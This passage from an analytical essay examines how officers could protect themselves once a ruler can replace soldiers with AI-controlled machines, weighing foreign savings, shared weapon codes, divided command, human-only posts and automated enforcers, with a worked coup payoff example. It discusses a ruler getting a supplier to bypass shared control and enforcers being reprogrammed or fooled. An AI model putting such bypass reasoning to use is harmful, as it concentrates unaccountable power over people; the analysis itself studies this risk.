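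Before the last stage, the money makes the officers more dangerous to the ruler, since a general with a year's revenue in cash can pay other units to stay in their barracks during a coup. After it, the officers are rich but unarmed, and the ruler can confiscate what he paid them.

### Assets the ruler cannot reach

Officers could keep their money abroad, or in a form the ruler cannot easily find. This would let them keep the spoils they have already received, but it would give them much less leverage than this kind of exit gave medieval merchants, because the ruler does not need their savings.

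Foreign bank deposits do not protect a general's command or his life. A ruler who wants the money back can arrest him or his children and wait for him to transfer it. To avoid this, the general would have to leave with his family before the machines that would replace his troops were ready, and the ruler could refuse to let them travel. The government of the country where the bank is may also freeze his account, to please the ruler or to punish the general for what he did in the ruler's service.

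Savings abroad also reduce what supporters lose if a coup fails. Suppose the officers with five payments left own property at home worth 10, which they expect to keep if they stay loyal. Loyalty is then worth 22.3. A coup is worth 0.3 × 70, or 21, because they lose the property if it fails, so they stay loyal. If they move the 10 abroad, they keep it even if the coup fails. The coup is then worth 28, and they revolt. A ruler who understood this would try to stop the transfers. The property would not deter officers who believed he would seize it even if they stayed loyal.

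Medieval kings faced a version of this problem. In the late first millennium, European rulers were short of coin and rewarded their supporters mainly with land. According to Paine, these grants allowed a hereditary nobility to build up wealth and armed force beyond the king's control. France's Capetian kings, whose dynasty began in the tenth century, were weaker than the most powerful duchies, such as Burgundy, for centuries. By securing their reward in land, the supporters had become the king's rivals. Money in a foreign bank is less dangerous to a ruler than a duchy because it doesn't come with tenants or castles.

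### Divided command

Officers who wanted to keep power as well as money could demand a share in controlling the machines. A ruler who agreed could not use the machines against his officers unless some of them consented. Forethought recommends shared control for democracies, and it also advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers.

How much protection supporters get depends on the details of the arrangement. Suppose five officers each hold part of a code, and any three of them can release the weapons. If the ruler appoints a successor whenever an officer retires, and one retires every two years, his appointees will be a majority after six years. If the remaining officers choose the successor, the guarantee can last much longer. But the ruler might avoid the code by building a separate force, or by persuading one of the suppliers to give him a way around it.

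A shared code is mostly defensive, because it lets officers block an order but not launch an attack. It can still bring down a ruler. If protesters or rebels reached the palace and three of the five officers refused to release the machines, he would be as helpless as Ceauşescu was when his army stopped obeying him.

Giving each commander his own machines protects him better but also makes him a greater threat to the ruler. Iraqi governments have at times agreed to autonomy for the Kurdish north, and the Kurds' own militia, the Peshmerga, made it risky for those governments to break their word. Meng and colleagues point out that when the government was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the same militia helped the region secede in practice, though not formally.

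Dividing the machines equally is not necessarily safest for the commanders. Three commanders with equal forces are in more danger than three with forces of 3, 4 and 5, by the reasoning of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. Any two equals can remove the third, and neither is then strong enough to remove the other. In the unequal group, the weaker member of any pair would expect to be removed next, and so has reason not to join.

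### Posts that must stay human

The last arrangement is a rule that reserves certain jobs, such as guarding the palace, loading weapons or signing arrest warrants, for people rather than machines. It keeps some supporters on the payroll and preserves their ability to refuse. If 60 soldiers in the right place can depose a president, the rule need not cover many posts, but it has to include those whose holders could do the ruler real harm, such as his guards and the men who supply the machines with ammunition. Officers in a regiment on a distant frontier would keep their salaries but have little power over him.

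Officers could also check whether the ruler was keeping the rule without understanding any software. Anyone can see whether soldiers or robots are standing at the palace gate, so a breach would be a focal point, unlike a hidden override.

The rule can lose its value even if the ruler formally obeys it, because officials may sign whatever the software proposes. The ruler could also fill the reserved posts with loyalists, which Egorov and Sonin say is common in dictatorships. Competition with foreign rivals might give him a more respectable excuse to abandon the rule, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

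Any post that lets supporters refuse an order can also be used to plot against the ruler. According to Paine, members of African ethnic groups with positions in the central government attempt coups more often, and succeed more often, than members of groups without them. For this reason, many leaders keep the defence ministry for themselves or give it only to members of their own party. A ruler would probably be most opposed to keeping people, rather than machines, in the posts closest to him, and those are the posts that would protect his supporters.

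If no people remained who could punish the ruler, an automated enforcer would have to detect a broken promise and punish him by more than he had gained from breaking it, even if he ordered it to stop. It would also have to resist attempts by either side to reprogram or fool it, because supporters who could fake a breach could use it to overthrow a ruler who had kept his word. Forethought expects AI systems to have less information about their circumstances than people do, and to be easier to fool.
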